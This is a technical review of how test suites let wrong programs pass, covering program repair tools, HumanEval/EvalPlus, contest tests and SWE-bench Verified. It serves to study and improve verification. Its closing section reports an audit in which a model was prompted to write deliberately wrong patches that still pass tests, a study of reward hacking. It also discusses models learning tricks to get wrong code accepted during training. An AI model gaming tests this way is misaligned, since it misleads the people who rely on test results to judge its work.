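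### How the repairs did on held-out tests

For the main experiment, Smith and colleagues ran GenProg and TrpAutoRepair on the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests and passed at least one. They gave each tool either all the instructor's tests or a random 25%, 50% or 75% of them, and repeated every attempt with 20 random seeds, for a total of 62,240 runs per tool. GenProg found a passing patch for 60% of the versions and TrpAutoRepair for 57%.

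They then ran the KLEE tests on these patches. The median patch from both GenProg and TrpAutoRepair passed 75% of them, and the averages were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. AE's patches did slightly worse, averaging 64.2%. TrpAutoRepair was especially likely to make a program worse if the program already passed most of its tests, and in those cases it often did. The researchers call this overfitting, the machine-learning term for a model that fits its training data but does poorly on new data.

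Stripping a patch down to its essential edits did not improve its results on the held-out tests. Combining at least three GenProg patches for the same program and returning the most common output did not help either, because the patches were too similar to correct each other's mistakes.

The students' own corrections overfitted too. Their grades depended on how many tests they passed, and the course's grading system told them that number but not what the tests were. Their results on the held-out tests were not significantly different from the tools'. They may have been aiming at the grade, or they may have made ordinary beginners' mistakes, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

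### Whether coverage predicted the quality of the repairs

Smith and colleagues report that suites with higher coverage led to better patches, but they use "coverage" to mean the share of the instructor's tests that the tool received, not the share of the code that those tests executed. For both tools, patches passed more of the held-out tests when a larger share of the instructor's tests guided the repair. The relationship was statistically clear but not large. A quarter of a suite might be only two or three tests. The experiment therefore shows that more tests help, but it doesn't show that code coverage can serve as a warning before training.

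The researchers then swapped the roles of the two suites and used the KLEE tests to guide the repairs. For both tools, the resulting patches did much worse on the instructor's tests than the earlier patches had done on the KLEE tests. The KLEE tests covered every branch of a correct solution, but this was not enough to make them a good guide for search.

*Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, a later study with some of the same researchers, measured code coverage directly. Motwani, Soto and colleagues ran four repair tools on 357 faults from the five Java programs in the original Defects4J. The tools produced patches for between 10.6% and 19.0% of the faults. They then checked these patches with separate, automatically generated tests. For the worst tool, 13.8% of the patches passed all of these tests. For the best tool, the paper gives two figures, 41.6% and 46.1%.

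After controlling for other factors, they found that larger test suites led to slightly better patches, while suites with higher coverage led to slightly worse ones. Both effects were extremely small, so the result is not a reason to prefer low coverage. But coverage would have been almost useless for predicting which suites would let wrong patches through.

One chapter of *Design of Repair Operators for Automated Program Repair* (Tan, 2017) draws test suites from larger collections of tests, runs repair tools on them, and checks whether the repaired program fails any test in the collection that the original program passed. Suites with higher coverage and mutation scores generally led to fewer such failures, and the trend was strongest for statement coverage.

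In Tan's data, test suites with higher mutation scores led to damaging repairs about half as often, but one in three still did. Among suites that produced a repair, 97 had a mutation score below 0.55, and 62 of those (64%) led to a repair that broke something. Of the 970 suites with scores up to 0.79, 347 did. Subtracting the first group leaves 285 of 873 (33%) for suites between the two scores. These counts combine suites of all sizes, so some of the improvement may come from having more tests.

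The two studies also measure different kinds of failure. A repair can break something that used to work, or it can fail to fully fix the original bug. Tan counts only the first kind, while the independent tests that Motwani and colleagues used can detect both. More coverage may protect existing behaviour without doing much to ensure that the new behaviour is right.

### Exposing the wrong patches afterwards

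Differential testing can compare a tool's patch with the developers' own fix. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited 33 studies of how researchers decide whether a patch is right in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*. The studies range from GenProg to present-day coding agents, which write tests and revise their code after seeing the results.

One method in the audit, DiffTGen, searches for inputs on which a patch and the developers' fix behave differently, then uses an oracle to decide which output is right. It found tests that exposed 39 of 79 suspect patches as incorrect. Some of the other 40 may be correct, so the share of incorrect patches it detected may be higher than 49%.

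A later method, RGT, generates random tests using the developers' fixed version as the reference. Its evaluation started with 638 patches for Defects4J faults. Earlier researchers had judged all 638 patches and labelled 381 of them wrong. RGT's tests exposed 274 of those 381 (72%), while DiffTGen exposed 143 (38%). DiffTGen had less time for its search and a different setup, so the gap doesn't show which part of DiffTGen is weaker.

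RGT also flagged 16 of the 257 patches that people had labelled correct after careful reading. On inspection, ten of these patches turned out to be wrong. The other six were false alarms, caused partly by inputs that the program was never meant to handle and partly by flaws or optimisations in the developers' fixes. In another study, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers judging each one, and all five agreed on only 118.

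The effect of additional tests depends on when they are added. Wu and colleagues point out that checking a fixed set of patches against more tests can only reduce the number accepted. If the tool searches again with the larger suite, it may find different patches, run out of time, or reject a correct repair because one of the new tests is wrong. The UnsatGuided method adds generated tests during the search. It reduced damage to existing behaviour in 16 of 19 relevant cases, but incomplete fixes improved in two cases and worsened in two. The expected outputs of some new tests were copied from the faulty program, so a patch could pass them only by keeping the bug.

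Counting the wrong patches a filter removes can also be misleading. Opad, which looks for crashes and memory errors, rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches, but adding it to a repair tool led to only one more correct repair. PATCH-SIM, which compares how a program runs before and after a patch, rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and none of 29 correct ones in its first evaluation. But it rejected 16 of 194 patches written by developers. In a later comparison of ten repair tools, filtering with PATCH-SIM reduced the number of correct top-ranked patches from 176 to 127.

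### How far these results apply

GenProg was unusually limited because it often could not produce a correct patch. Qi and colleagues compare it with SPR, a newer tool whose possible edits included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs. GenProg could have produced only three of those 20, so any patch it found that passed the tests for the other 17 was wrong. Another 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the program did, so a correct patch would have had to reproduce a new feature from a few tests.

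Some repair tools turn the tests into logical constraints and use a solver to find code that satisfies them, instead of editing at random. Le, Thung and colleagues found that these tools also overfit, on the student programs and on a second benchmark.

Language models can write new code and usually have a description of the task, so they should find correct programs more often than GenProg did. That lowers the share of accepted programs that are wrong, but it doesn't change which wrong programs a suite accepts. The share can still be high on hard tasks, as it was for Xu and colleagues' small model on TACO. Unlike GenProg, which starts afresh with every bug, a model trained by reinforcement learning on tests may learn a trick that gets a wrong program accepted on one task and reuse it on the next.

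## HumanEval, MBPP and contest problems: comparing solutions with a reference

Language models usually have to write a program from a description, whereas repair tools start from a faulty program. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of such writing problems. Each HumanEval problem gives the first line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do. People wrote both the problems and their tests. Crowd workers wrote MBPP's 974 problems. Researchers built both collections to compare models, and some now also use MBPP's tests to train them.

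In Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, the median HumanEval problem has seven tests. One problem asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's answer was in essence this:

```
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The last line turns the sorted list back into a set, and Python sets do not keep their order. HumanEval's tests include lists whose common elements are 2, 3 and 4, which happen to come out in ascending order, so the function passes. If both lists are [6, 8, 1], it returns [8, 1, 6]. Branch coverage does not reveal the bug, because the function has no branches and any single test executes all of it.

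### How EvalPlus adds tests

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to find such gaps by differential testing. For each problem, it works as follows:

1. It shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and asks for difficult new ones. Three prompts produce about 30 of these "seeds".
2. It picks an input at random and changes it slightly in a way that suits its type. A number goes up or down by one. A string loses, repeats or changes a piece. A list loses, repeats, gains or changes an item, and the same rules apply to the items inside it.
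3. It discards the new input if it breaks the problem's preconditions, such as n > 0. The researchers wrote these by hand for 83 of HumanEval's 164 problems. Valid inputs join the pool, so later changes can build on them.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, aiming for 1,000 new inputs within an hour.
5. It runs the model's program and the reference solution on every input, and rejects the program if an output differs or if it takes much longer than the reference.

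Step 2 is also called mutation, but it adds tests to a suite by changing inputs, whereas mutation testing measures a suite by changing the program. In the clamp example, an input mutation might turn clamp(-1, 0, 10) into clamp(-1, 1, 10), which exposes the faulty version that returns 0 instead of lo.

The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as HumanEval. EvalPlus now also includes MBPP+, which, according to Kiele and colleagues, covers 378 MBPP problems with 35 times as many tests.

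### How many wrong programs HumanEval had accepted

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, and nearly all scored lower on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval. When each model wrote one program per problem, the largest relative fall was 23%. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report. A program is counted as wrong if it fails HumanEval+, and the last column gives the share of wrong programs that the original tests accepted.

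| Model | Passed HumanEval | Passed HumanEval+ | Wrong programs HumanEval accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 (88.4%) | 125 (76.2%) | 20 of 39 (51%) |
| ChatGPT | 120 (73.2%) | 104 (63.4%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| CodeLlama 34B | 85 (51.8%) | 70 (42.7%) | 15 of 94 (16%) |
| CodeGen 16B | 54 (32.9%) | 44 (26.8%) | 10 of 120 (8%) |
| StableLM 7B | 4 (2.4%) | 4 (2.4%) | 0 of 160 (0%) |

The tests are the same in every row, yet their false acceptance rate ranges from zero for the weakest model to about half for the strongest. Weak models mostly write programs that fail on ordinary inputs, which any test catches. Strong models' mistakes tend to be in unusual cases. One exception to the trend is Phind-CodeLlama. It scored almost as well as ChatGPT on HumanEval, but the tests had accepted only 7 of its 54 wrong programs, so it overtook ChatGPT on HumanEval+.

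HumanEval's tests accepted 8% of the wrong mutants that Kiele and colleagues generated with mutmut. That figure is close to the tests' false acceptance rate for CodeGen 16B but far below the rate for GPT-4. A model improves during training while its test suite stays the same, so a false acceptance rate measured at the start may be too low by the end.

### Branches, mutants and other models' mistakes

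Running 764 tests on every program is slow, so Liu and colleagues also looked for a small subset that would do nearly as well. They kept HumanEval's own tests and added as few new ones as they could while preserving one of three things:

- every branch that the full suite covers;
- every mutant of the reference solution that the full suite kills;
- every wrong program by other models that the full suite rejects.

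For the third criterion, they left out the programs of the model they were evaluating. They then measured how much each small suite lowered the scores of 19 models. The full suite rejects 105 of these models' programs that HumanEval accepted. The next table, again calculated from the reported percentages, shows how many of the 105 each small suite catches.

| What the small suite preserves | Average tests per problem | Caught, GPT-4 | Caught, all 19 models |
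|---|---|---|---|
| Branches covered | 11.3 | 4 of 20 | 19 of 105 (18%) |
| Mutants killed | 11.4 | 9 of 20 | 26 of 105 (25%) |
| Other models' wrong programs rejected | 13.2 to 13.8 | 16 of 20 | 95 of 105 (90%) |
| All three | 15.4 to 16.1 | 17 of 20 | 96 of 105 (91%) |

The suites in the second row kill every mutant that hundreds of tests per problem can kill, but they still accept three quarters of the programs that HumanEval wrongly accepted. Of GPT-4's 39 wrong programs, the branch suites accept 41%, the mutant suites 28%, and the suites built from other models' mistakes 10%. The mutant suites do better than the branch suites with almost the same number of tests, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' findings on real Java faults, but both still accept most of the programs that HumanEval wrongly accepted.

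The third criterion leads partly because it adds more tests, about four per problem, while the other two add fewer than two. It still catches more wrong programs per added test, though Liu and colleagues did not report how many the same number of randomly chosen tests would catch. Several of the 19 models are different sizes of the same model, so they may share mistakes that a new model would not make. The method also needs a strong test suite to begin with, to determine which of the other models' programs are wrong.

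In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues report a similar experience with contest problems. They first tried to choose tests by code coverage and other standard criteria, which "proved ineffective", though they give no figures for this attempt. They then chose tests using wrong solutions that they generated with models of several sizes. Their best suites detected 93% of wrong solutions, but they generated those solutions in the same way as the ones they used to choose tests, which probably inflates the result.

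### Contest problems and programs that are too slow

A program in a programming contest must print the correct answer for each input within a time limit. The official tests for most contest problems are not public, so collections of these problems for training often use substitute tests. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of programs that pass the tests in the APPS collection are wrong, and that 46% of those that pass the tests in CodeContests give the right answers but are too slow for the official tests. Both figures are shares of accepted programs, so they depend on who wrote the programs.

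HardTestGen, their method for building better tests, uses the language model GPT-4o to create four kinds of input:

- ten small inputs that GPT-4o writes directly, imitating the examples in the problem description;
- twenty random inputs from a generator program that GPT-4o writes to respect the allowed ranges;
- for problems with only a few possible answers, such as yes and no, ten inputs from a separate generator for each answer, in place of the random ones;
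- "hacking" inputs, for which GPT-4o describes flawed solutions, works out when they would fail or run too slowly, and writes a generator for each such case.

GPT-4o also writes a validator to discard inputs that break the problem's rules. HardTestGen then runs up to eight human-written solutions on the remaining inputs. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, it treats their matching outputs as correct. The resulting collection, HardTests, has 26,600 problems, and generating tests cost an average of $0.23 per problem.

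The team's conference poster, *HardTestGen* (2026), shows why the hacking inputs matter. An AtCoder problem gives the heights of a row of squares and asks for the longest walk to the right that never goes up. A slow solution walks as far as it can from each square. With random heights, the average walk is less than one step, so a row of 100,000 squares takes roughly 70,000 steps. If the heights fall steadily from left to right, every walk reaches the end of the row, and the total is about 5 billion steps. The falling row adds no coverage because random rows already execute every branch of the slow solution.

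To evaluate the tests, He and colleagues collected ten programs from each of three models for each of 1,253 problems and obtained official verdicts on them. They also collected ten human submissions, with official verdicts, for each of 800 Codeforces problems. Precision is the share of programs the tests accept that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept. Each cell in the table gives precision, then recall, averaged over four difficulty levels.

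| Who wrote the programs | TACO's tests | CodeContests' tests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61%, 79% | 52%, 86% | 79%, 92% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70%, 79% | 62%, 90% | 82%, 95% |
| GPT-4o | 88%, 75% | 85%, 89% | 93%, 96% |
| People | 81%, 81% | 78%, 86% | 79%, 93% |

For model-written programs, HardTests does better on both measures, so it accepts less wrong code without rejecting more correct code. For human submissions, its precision is slightly below TACO's. He and colleagues attribute the difference to speed. Large inputs are good at catching slow programs, and 30.0% of the models' wrong programs failed because they were too slow, compared with 14.9% of the wrong human submissions.

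Precision depended heavily on the kind of input. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it was 42% with only the inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, 65% after adding the random or per-answer inputs, and 79% after adding the hacking inputs, while recall fell by less than one percentage point. But on the hardest problems, precision was still only 56%, so nearly half of the accepted programs were wrong.

### What better contest tests did for training

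He et al. also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on about 5,000 problems that appear in both TACO and HardTests. One run used TACO's tests for the reward, and the other used those from HardTests. They evaluated the model on 105 contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

| Model | Solved on one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 59 of 105 |
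| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 60 of 105 |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 68 of 105 |

Training on the weaker tests slightly lowered the success rate on a single attempt, and training on the better tests raised it by about one point. The difference over ten attempts is larger, but it amounts to eight problems and comes from one run with each set of tests. TACO's tests also reject about a fifth of correct programs. The improvement could therefore come from fewer false rejections as much as from fewer false acceptances, and this experiment cannot separate the two.

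In a second experiment, they trained the same model to imitate its own earlier answers. One version imitated only programs HardTests accepted, another only programs it rejected, and a third a random mixture. All three did worse than the original model on a single attempt. Over ten attempts, the version trained on accepted programs solved 60.0% of the problems, and the one trained on rejected programs solved 54.9%.

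Ye and colleagues report improvements of 3% to 5% on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench from training with their own generated tests.

### Why more tests of the same kind stop helping

EvalPlus and HardTestGen both generate many tests, but extra tests are of little use if they catch the same programs as the earlier ones. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, describe this with an approximation from survey statistics:

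```
n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)
detection rate ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^n_eff
```

Here n is the number of tests, p is the average probability that one test exposes a wrong program, and ρ is the average correlation between tests. If the tests are independent, ρ is 0 and n_eff equals n. Otherwise n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many tests there are. With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, ten tests detect about 69% of wrong programs and 100 tests detect 87%. Adding more tests cannot raise this above 89%, the rate for ten independent tests.

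The formula describes the plateau well enough but can mislead us about its cause. If a generator draws its inputs independently, its tests are independent for any one wrong program, and enough of them will expose the program as long as the generator can produce a suitable input. The correlation appears when we average over many programs, some of which are hard for every test to expose. A plateau therefore suggests that some wrong programs fail only on inputs that the generator almost never produces, so drawing more inputs from it won't help much to expose them. The slow AtCoder solution is one such program when the heights are random.

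Ma and colleagues compared several generators on 270 recent contest problems, with an average of 41 wrong human submissions per problem.

| Source of the inputs | Wrong programs rejected, 20 tests | Wrong programs rejected, 50 tests | Problems with every wrong program rejected, 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random generation | 78% | 81% | 17% |
| EvalPlus | 68% | 71% | 15% |
| SAGA | 86% | 91% | 33% |

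Increasing the number of random tests from 20 to 50 reduced the share of missed programs only from 22% to 19%. EvalPlus did worse than random generation, perhaps because small changes to small seeds seldom produce the large inputs that contest problems need. SAGA, the method Ma and colleagues propose, gives a language model correct human solutions, along with failed submissions and the same person's later corrections. The model uses them to write generators for inputs that expose typical mistakes.

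The last column is more worrying if the tests are used as a reward, because a model that tries many programs on the same problem can be rewarded for a wrong one if the tests accept any. SAGA's tests rejected 91% of the wrong programs, but they accepted at least one on two thirds of the problems.

Ma and colleagues also submitted model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to LeetCode, a programming exercise site with its own tests. Those tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard problems.

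### Whether models make the mistakes that mutants imitate

The competent programmer hypothesis is that wrong programs are nearly right. *A New Perspective on the Competent Programmer Hypothesis* describes past findings on this as contradictory, even for human programmers. For model-written code, the evidence suggests the hypothesis holds for some mistakes but fails for many others, especially on contest problems.

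ChatGPT's function for common elements fits the hypothesis, since removing one conversion to a set would correct it. The slow solutions do not fit it. The fast solution to the AtCoder problem goes along the row once, while the slow one needs a second loop inside the first, and the usual mutation operators never add a loop. Slow programs made up almost a third of the models' wrong programs in He and colleagues' sample. *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (2024) identifies 17 types of mistake in code from two leading models, not counting syntax errors, including ten that earlier studies had overlooked.

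Models tend to make the same mistakes as each other. When Ma and colleagues plotted errors by which tests exposed them, models' errors clustered tightly, while people's were widely spread. This could explain why other models' wrong programs worked so well for choosing tests in EvalPlus. Tests built around model errors may therefore do badly at catching human ones, though that matters less if the tests are used only to evaluate models.

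Kiele and colleagues' data allow a direct comparison between mutants and bugs that models plant on purpose. The researchers gave five models two prompts and did not show the models the tests. One prompt let the model plan its bug freely, and the other made it fill in a short template. The table shows the share of programs known to be wrong that the original tests accepted.

| Source of the bugs | HumanEval | MBPP |
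|---|---|---|
| mutmut's fixed rules | 8% | 11% |
| Five models, free planning | 6% to 21% | 11% to 35% |
| Five models, short template | 4% to 9% | 7% to 12% |

With the template, the planted bugs were about as easy to catch as mutants, so a bug isn't harder to detect just because a model wrote it. The prompt also affected how easy the bugs were to catch. A bug that a model plants on request may differ from one it makes by accident.

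*SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) based mutants for large software projects on errors that models commonly make, which imitated accidental mistakes more closely. Test suites written by language models detected 40% of these mutants and 71% of conventional mutants. Some of that gap exists because Sun and colleagues kept only mutants that several model-written suites had already missed.

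None of these studies measures how many edits separate a model's wrong programs from the nearest correct ones, a measurement that would test the hypothesis directly. A test writer needs to know whether tests that kill mutants also catch models' mistakes, and in the EvalPlus figures they mostly didn't.

### Where comparison with a reference goes wrong

Differential testing is only as good as the reference solution. Liu and colleagues wrote their own solutions to the HumanEval problems, compared them with the originals and found 18 of the originals defective, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One was supposed to check dates and contained this condition:

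```
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates "and" before "or", so the condition is true whenever the day is above 30, whatever the month, and the function rejects 31 December. None of HumanEval's own tests revealed this. If EvalPlus had used this reference for its new tests, it would have rejected correct programs and accepted any program with the same mistake.

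Using several references helps only if they fail in different ways. *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Tricky Bugs* (2024) compares a program with variants written by a language model, but doesn't treat the most common output as correct, because the variants are likely to share the program's defects. HardTestGen avoids some of this risk by using human-written solutions. But if it drops inputs on which the solutions disagree, it may lose some of the hardest valid cases along with the invalid ones. It also cannot build tests for problems without a reference solution, about a third of those He and colleagues collected.

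Many problems have more than one right answer, such as a set whose elements can come in any order or any sequence of moves that reaches a goal. In HardTests, 25.4% of the problems need a special function to decide whether two outputs are equivalent, and GPT-4o writes that function too. A mistake in that function could make any test for the problem accept wrong outputs or reject right ones. Some problem descriptions don't fully specify the right answer. One MBPP problem asks for a function that merges three dictionaries but doesn't specify which value to keep when two share a key. If a test includes a shared key, a solution must make the same arbitrary choice as the reference to pass.

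Invalid inputs cause a similar problem. Kiele and colleagues inspected mutants by hand and found three that misbehaved only on inputs that the task description ruled out, such as negative numbers where it required positive ones. They counted these as equivalent to the original, but a generator that ignored the restriction would have reported three faults. EvalPlus's preconditions and HardTestGen's validators are meant to prevent this, but both depend on a person or model understanding the description correctly.

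Even when the reference is correct and the inputs are valid, agreement with the reference covers only the inputs tested. The wrong programs that EvalPlus caught in Kiele and colleagues' study were mostly not very subtle, and the median share of extended tests they failed was typically 10% to 30%. But some of the wrong programs that the researchers found by hand had passed every extended test. One HumanEval problem is to count how often one string occurs inside another, and even the extended tests never search for an empty string. A program can therefore get that case wrong and still agree with the reference on every test.

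## SWE-bench Verified: wrong patches that pass, and stronger tests that reject correct ones

A SWE-bench task requires a model to change an existing software project, while a HumanEval or contest problem requires one short program. Tests can check only a small part of what a change to an existing project might break. The SWE-bench tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django and the astronomy library Astropy.

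OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how a task works. The model gets an issue (a bug report or change request) and the project's repository (its code and other files) from before the developers addressed it. The model returns a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. A checker applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the fix, so it can catch patches that break other behavior. The developers' own fix is the reference patch, and the tests come from the same change to the project.

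In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers looked for vague descriptions, tests that rejected correct fixes, and tests that failed because of the computer's setup, all of which make models look worse than they are. They were not asked to look for tests that accept wrong patches, which inflate models' scores.

### A patch that makes half of a change

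Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, describe a wrong patch that passed the tests for the task django-11276. Django's function escape() replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages with codes. The issue asked, among other things, for escape() to replace an apostrophe with `&#x27;` instead of `&#39;`. Another function, urlize(), turns web addresses into links. It receives text that escape() has already processed, so it first has to turn the codes back into characters, but it handled only the old code for an apostrophe.

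The reference patch updates both functions. A patch from the coding agent Trae updates only escape(), so a link to an address with an apostrophe can come out wrong. In simplified form, these are the developers' check and one that would have caught the mistake:

```
assert escape(text) == expected_text       # both patches pass
assert urlize(address) == expected_link    # only the reference patch passes
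```

The developers' tests never run the code in urlize() that handles the link. Measuring coverage of the changed lines would reveal this for the reference patch, which changes lines in urlize(), but not for Trae's patch, which changes only lines in escape() that the tests run.

### SWE-ABS: coverage first, then mutants

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for all 500 tasks, with GPT-5 writing the new tests. Their method begins with coverage:

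1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and writes more tests.
2. It reviews its tests and loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.
3. A technique called program slicing finds the code related to the patch. Starting from each changed line, it follows variables back to the lines that set them and forward to the lines that use them.
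4. A coverage tool lists the related lines that no test executes, and GPT-5 writes tests for those.

Slicing covers only the function or class that the reference patch changes. In the Django example, it would include urlize() because the patch edits it, but it would miss a dependent function that the patch doesn't change.

GPT-5 then writes up to two mutants per task, which are patches meant to be wrong but still pass the developers' tests. Three language models vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves like the reference patch. GPT-5 writes a test to reject any mutant that passes the tests but is judged wrong, and loosens any test that rejects a mutant judged equivalent. On a sample of 100 mutants, the votes on equivalence matched human judgements 98% of the time.

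One Astropy task, which is to make a file reader case-insensitive, shows why the mutants are needed. In these files, "NO" marks a missing value. The reference patch converts each value to capitals before comparing it with "NO", while a mutant accepts only "NO" and "no". The developers' tests execute the changed line but use only those two spellings, so the mutant passes even though it mishandles "No".

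Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on patches from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. The table shows what each part of the method contributed.

| Tests added | Tasks where an accepted patch now fails | Average fall in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's first extra tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| … and tests for unexecuted code | 198 | 11.3 points |
| … and tests against mutants | 251 | 14.6 points |

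Asking a capable model for more tests produced most of the effect. After that, the mutants helped considerably more than coverage did. But each step also added tests, and the experiment had no comparison suite with the same number of additional ordinary tests.

The agents had submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed the strengthened ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. The 19.8% is a share of accepted patches, so it isn't the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong patches that the tests accept. Thirty agents attempting 500 tasks each would produce 15,000 patches, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If every patch that failed either set of tests was wrong, the original tests accepted 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches, or about 36%.

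### New tests that copy the reference patch

That assumption fails for some of the new tests. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 had tests tied to the reference patch, even though GPT-5 had already tried to loosen such tests.

One of the 53 concerns pytest, a testing tool that crashed when displaying certain binary data. The developers fixed it by calling a function that displays such data safely, and chose to cut the text off at 42 characters. The issue does not mention a length, and the function's default limit is 240. But a new test limited the output to 42 characters, so it would have rejected a correct patch that kept the default.

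The researchers revised or removed these tests before calculating their main results. If they had excluded the 53 tasks instead, the strengthened tests would have rejected 1,683 patches (15.2%) on 206 tasks. The other 501 rejections, almost a quarter of the total, come from tasks where the new tests were initially unfair, so their validity depends on whether the revisions made those tests fair.

Yu and colleagues call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with problematic tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. A bad test might reject every correct patch except the reference, or only an unusual one. Yu and colleagues also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, and found 47 with faulty logic and 35 with incomplete fixes. Their named categories didn't include correct patches, so these counts can't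 be used to work out what share of the rejections were wrong.

Some rejections are also debatable. One Django task is to find a simpler way to pass a database password to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text first. A new test uses a number as the password, and 25 accepted patches fail it because they lack the conversion. A number would make those patches crash, but the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention non-text passwords. A reviewer could reasonably call the missing conversion a bug or decide that the task did not require the conversion.

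Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study, PatchDiff, that used differential testing on 877 accepted patches for SWE-bench Verified. It found that 260 behaved differently from the reference patch on some input. People examined 77 of these 260 and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

### Mutants made by rules and by a model

Li and colleagues used mutants, which are altered versions of the reference patch, to identify weak test suites before adding any tests. They generated some by applying 32 fixed rules from Python mutation tools, with ten attempts per rule, to the functions that the reference patch changes. They also showed GPT-5-mini the existing tests and asked it for ten plausible but wrong versions of the patch. They then discarded mutants that changed only names, comments or formatting, or that a language model judged equivalent to the reference.

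At least one mutant survived the developers' tests on 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). The model's mutants survived on 380 tasks, but mutants made by fixed rules survived on only 50, so testing with the fixed rules alone would have revealed no gap in 90% of the suites.

The figure of 50 is surprisingly low. On the 211 tasks for which the researchers later added tests, the developers' tests executed, on average, only 40.8% of the lines in the patched region. A mutant in a line that no test runs always survives, so the fixed rules should have produced survivors on many of those tasks. The filters may have discarded some of these survivors.

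The researchers also studied 77 of the 385 tasks by hand to find out why wrong versions had survived:

- on 43 tasks, the tests used too few kinds of input;
- on 15, they skipped one of the paths that the patch changes;
- on 13, they checked the result too loosely;
- on six, they ran in a cleaner setup than real users have.

Coverage directly identifies only the 15 skipped paths. In one of the 13 loosely checked tasks, a function should return a series of Page objects, but the test converts the result to a list and compares only the contents, so a function that returns a plain list also passes.

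GPT-5-mini then wrote tests to separate the reference patch from the surviving mutants. To find tests that were too specific, the researchers rewrote the reference patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or replacing one kind of loop with another. They discarded any test that failed on a rewritten version. This check would not catch the 42-character limit in the pytest example, because every rewritten version would still cut the text at 42 characters, so a language model also screened the tests. The two checks removed 302 of 1,316 tests (23%).

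The remaining tests rejected 329 patches by ten leading agents. The agents' published scores imply that 3,851 of their patches had passed the original tests, so the new tests rejected about 8.5%, less than half the share that SWE-ABS rejected. The agent that led the SWE-ABS ranking scored 72.4% with these tests and 62.2% with those from SWE-ABS. SWE-ABS may have given the lower score because it found more wrong patches, rejected more correct ones, or both.

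Different methods also catch different patches. Li and colleagues ran UTBoost, an earlier method that asks a model for more tests without using mutants, on the same ten agents. It rejected 129 patches, only 14 of which were among the 329. According to Wu and colleagues, UTBoost's developers also found errors in the script that reads the test logs, and correcting them changed the verdict on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified without any change to the tests.

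Two of the researchers checked 66 of the rejected patches for false rejections and concluded that all 66 patches were wrong, though elsewhere they mention one ambiguous case. If one in 66 rejections were mistaken, the new tests would have rejected about five correct patches out of more than 3,500. That false rejection rate is very low, but the researchers who checked the patches had built the method and used the reference patch to judge the others.

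### Rajan's audit of deliberately wrong patches

In SWE-ABS, the accepted patches came from agents that were trying to solve the task. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often someone can deliberately get a wrong patch accepted. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for patches that would pass the existing tests while changing the program's behaviour. If the first attempts at a task failed, the model got two more rounds, with the logs of its failures.

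A wrong patch passed the tests on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, or about 29%. On nine of those tasks, this happened in the first round. The other five required feedback, which also helped Gemini 3.1 Pro get wrong programs past HumanEval's tests.

Rajan repeated the experiment on R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, where the tests determine the reward. He drew 20 tasks at random from six projects and allowed one attempt each. One task failed because of a connection error with the model, and on three others the patch could not be applied. On four of the remaining 16 tasks (25%), a wrong patch passed the tests.

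Both samples are small. Even if the 49 tasks were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 42%, and for the 16 tasks the range is about 10% to 50%. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, Astropy and Django, and projects differ greatly in how well their tests constrain a patch. SWE-ABS exposed an accepted wrong patch on 18 of 22 Astropy tasks and 102 of 231 Django tasks, but on only 9 of 32 tasks from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library.

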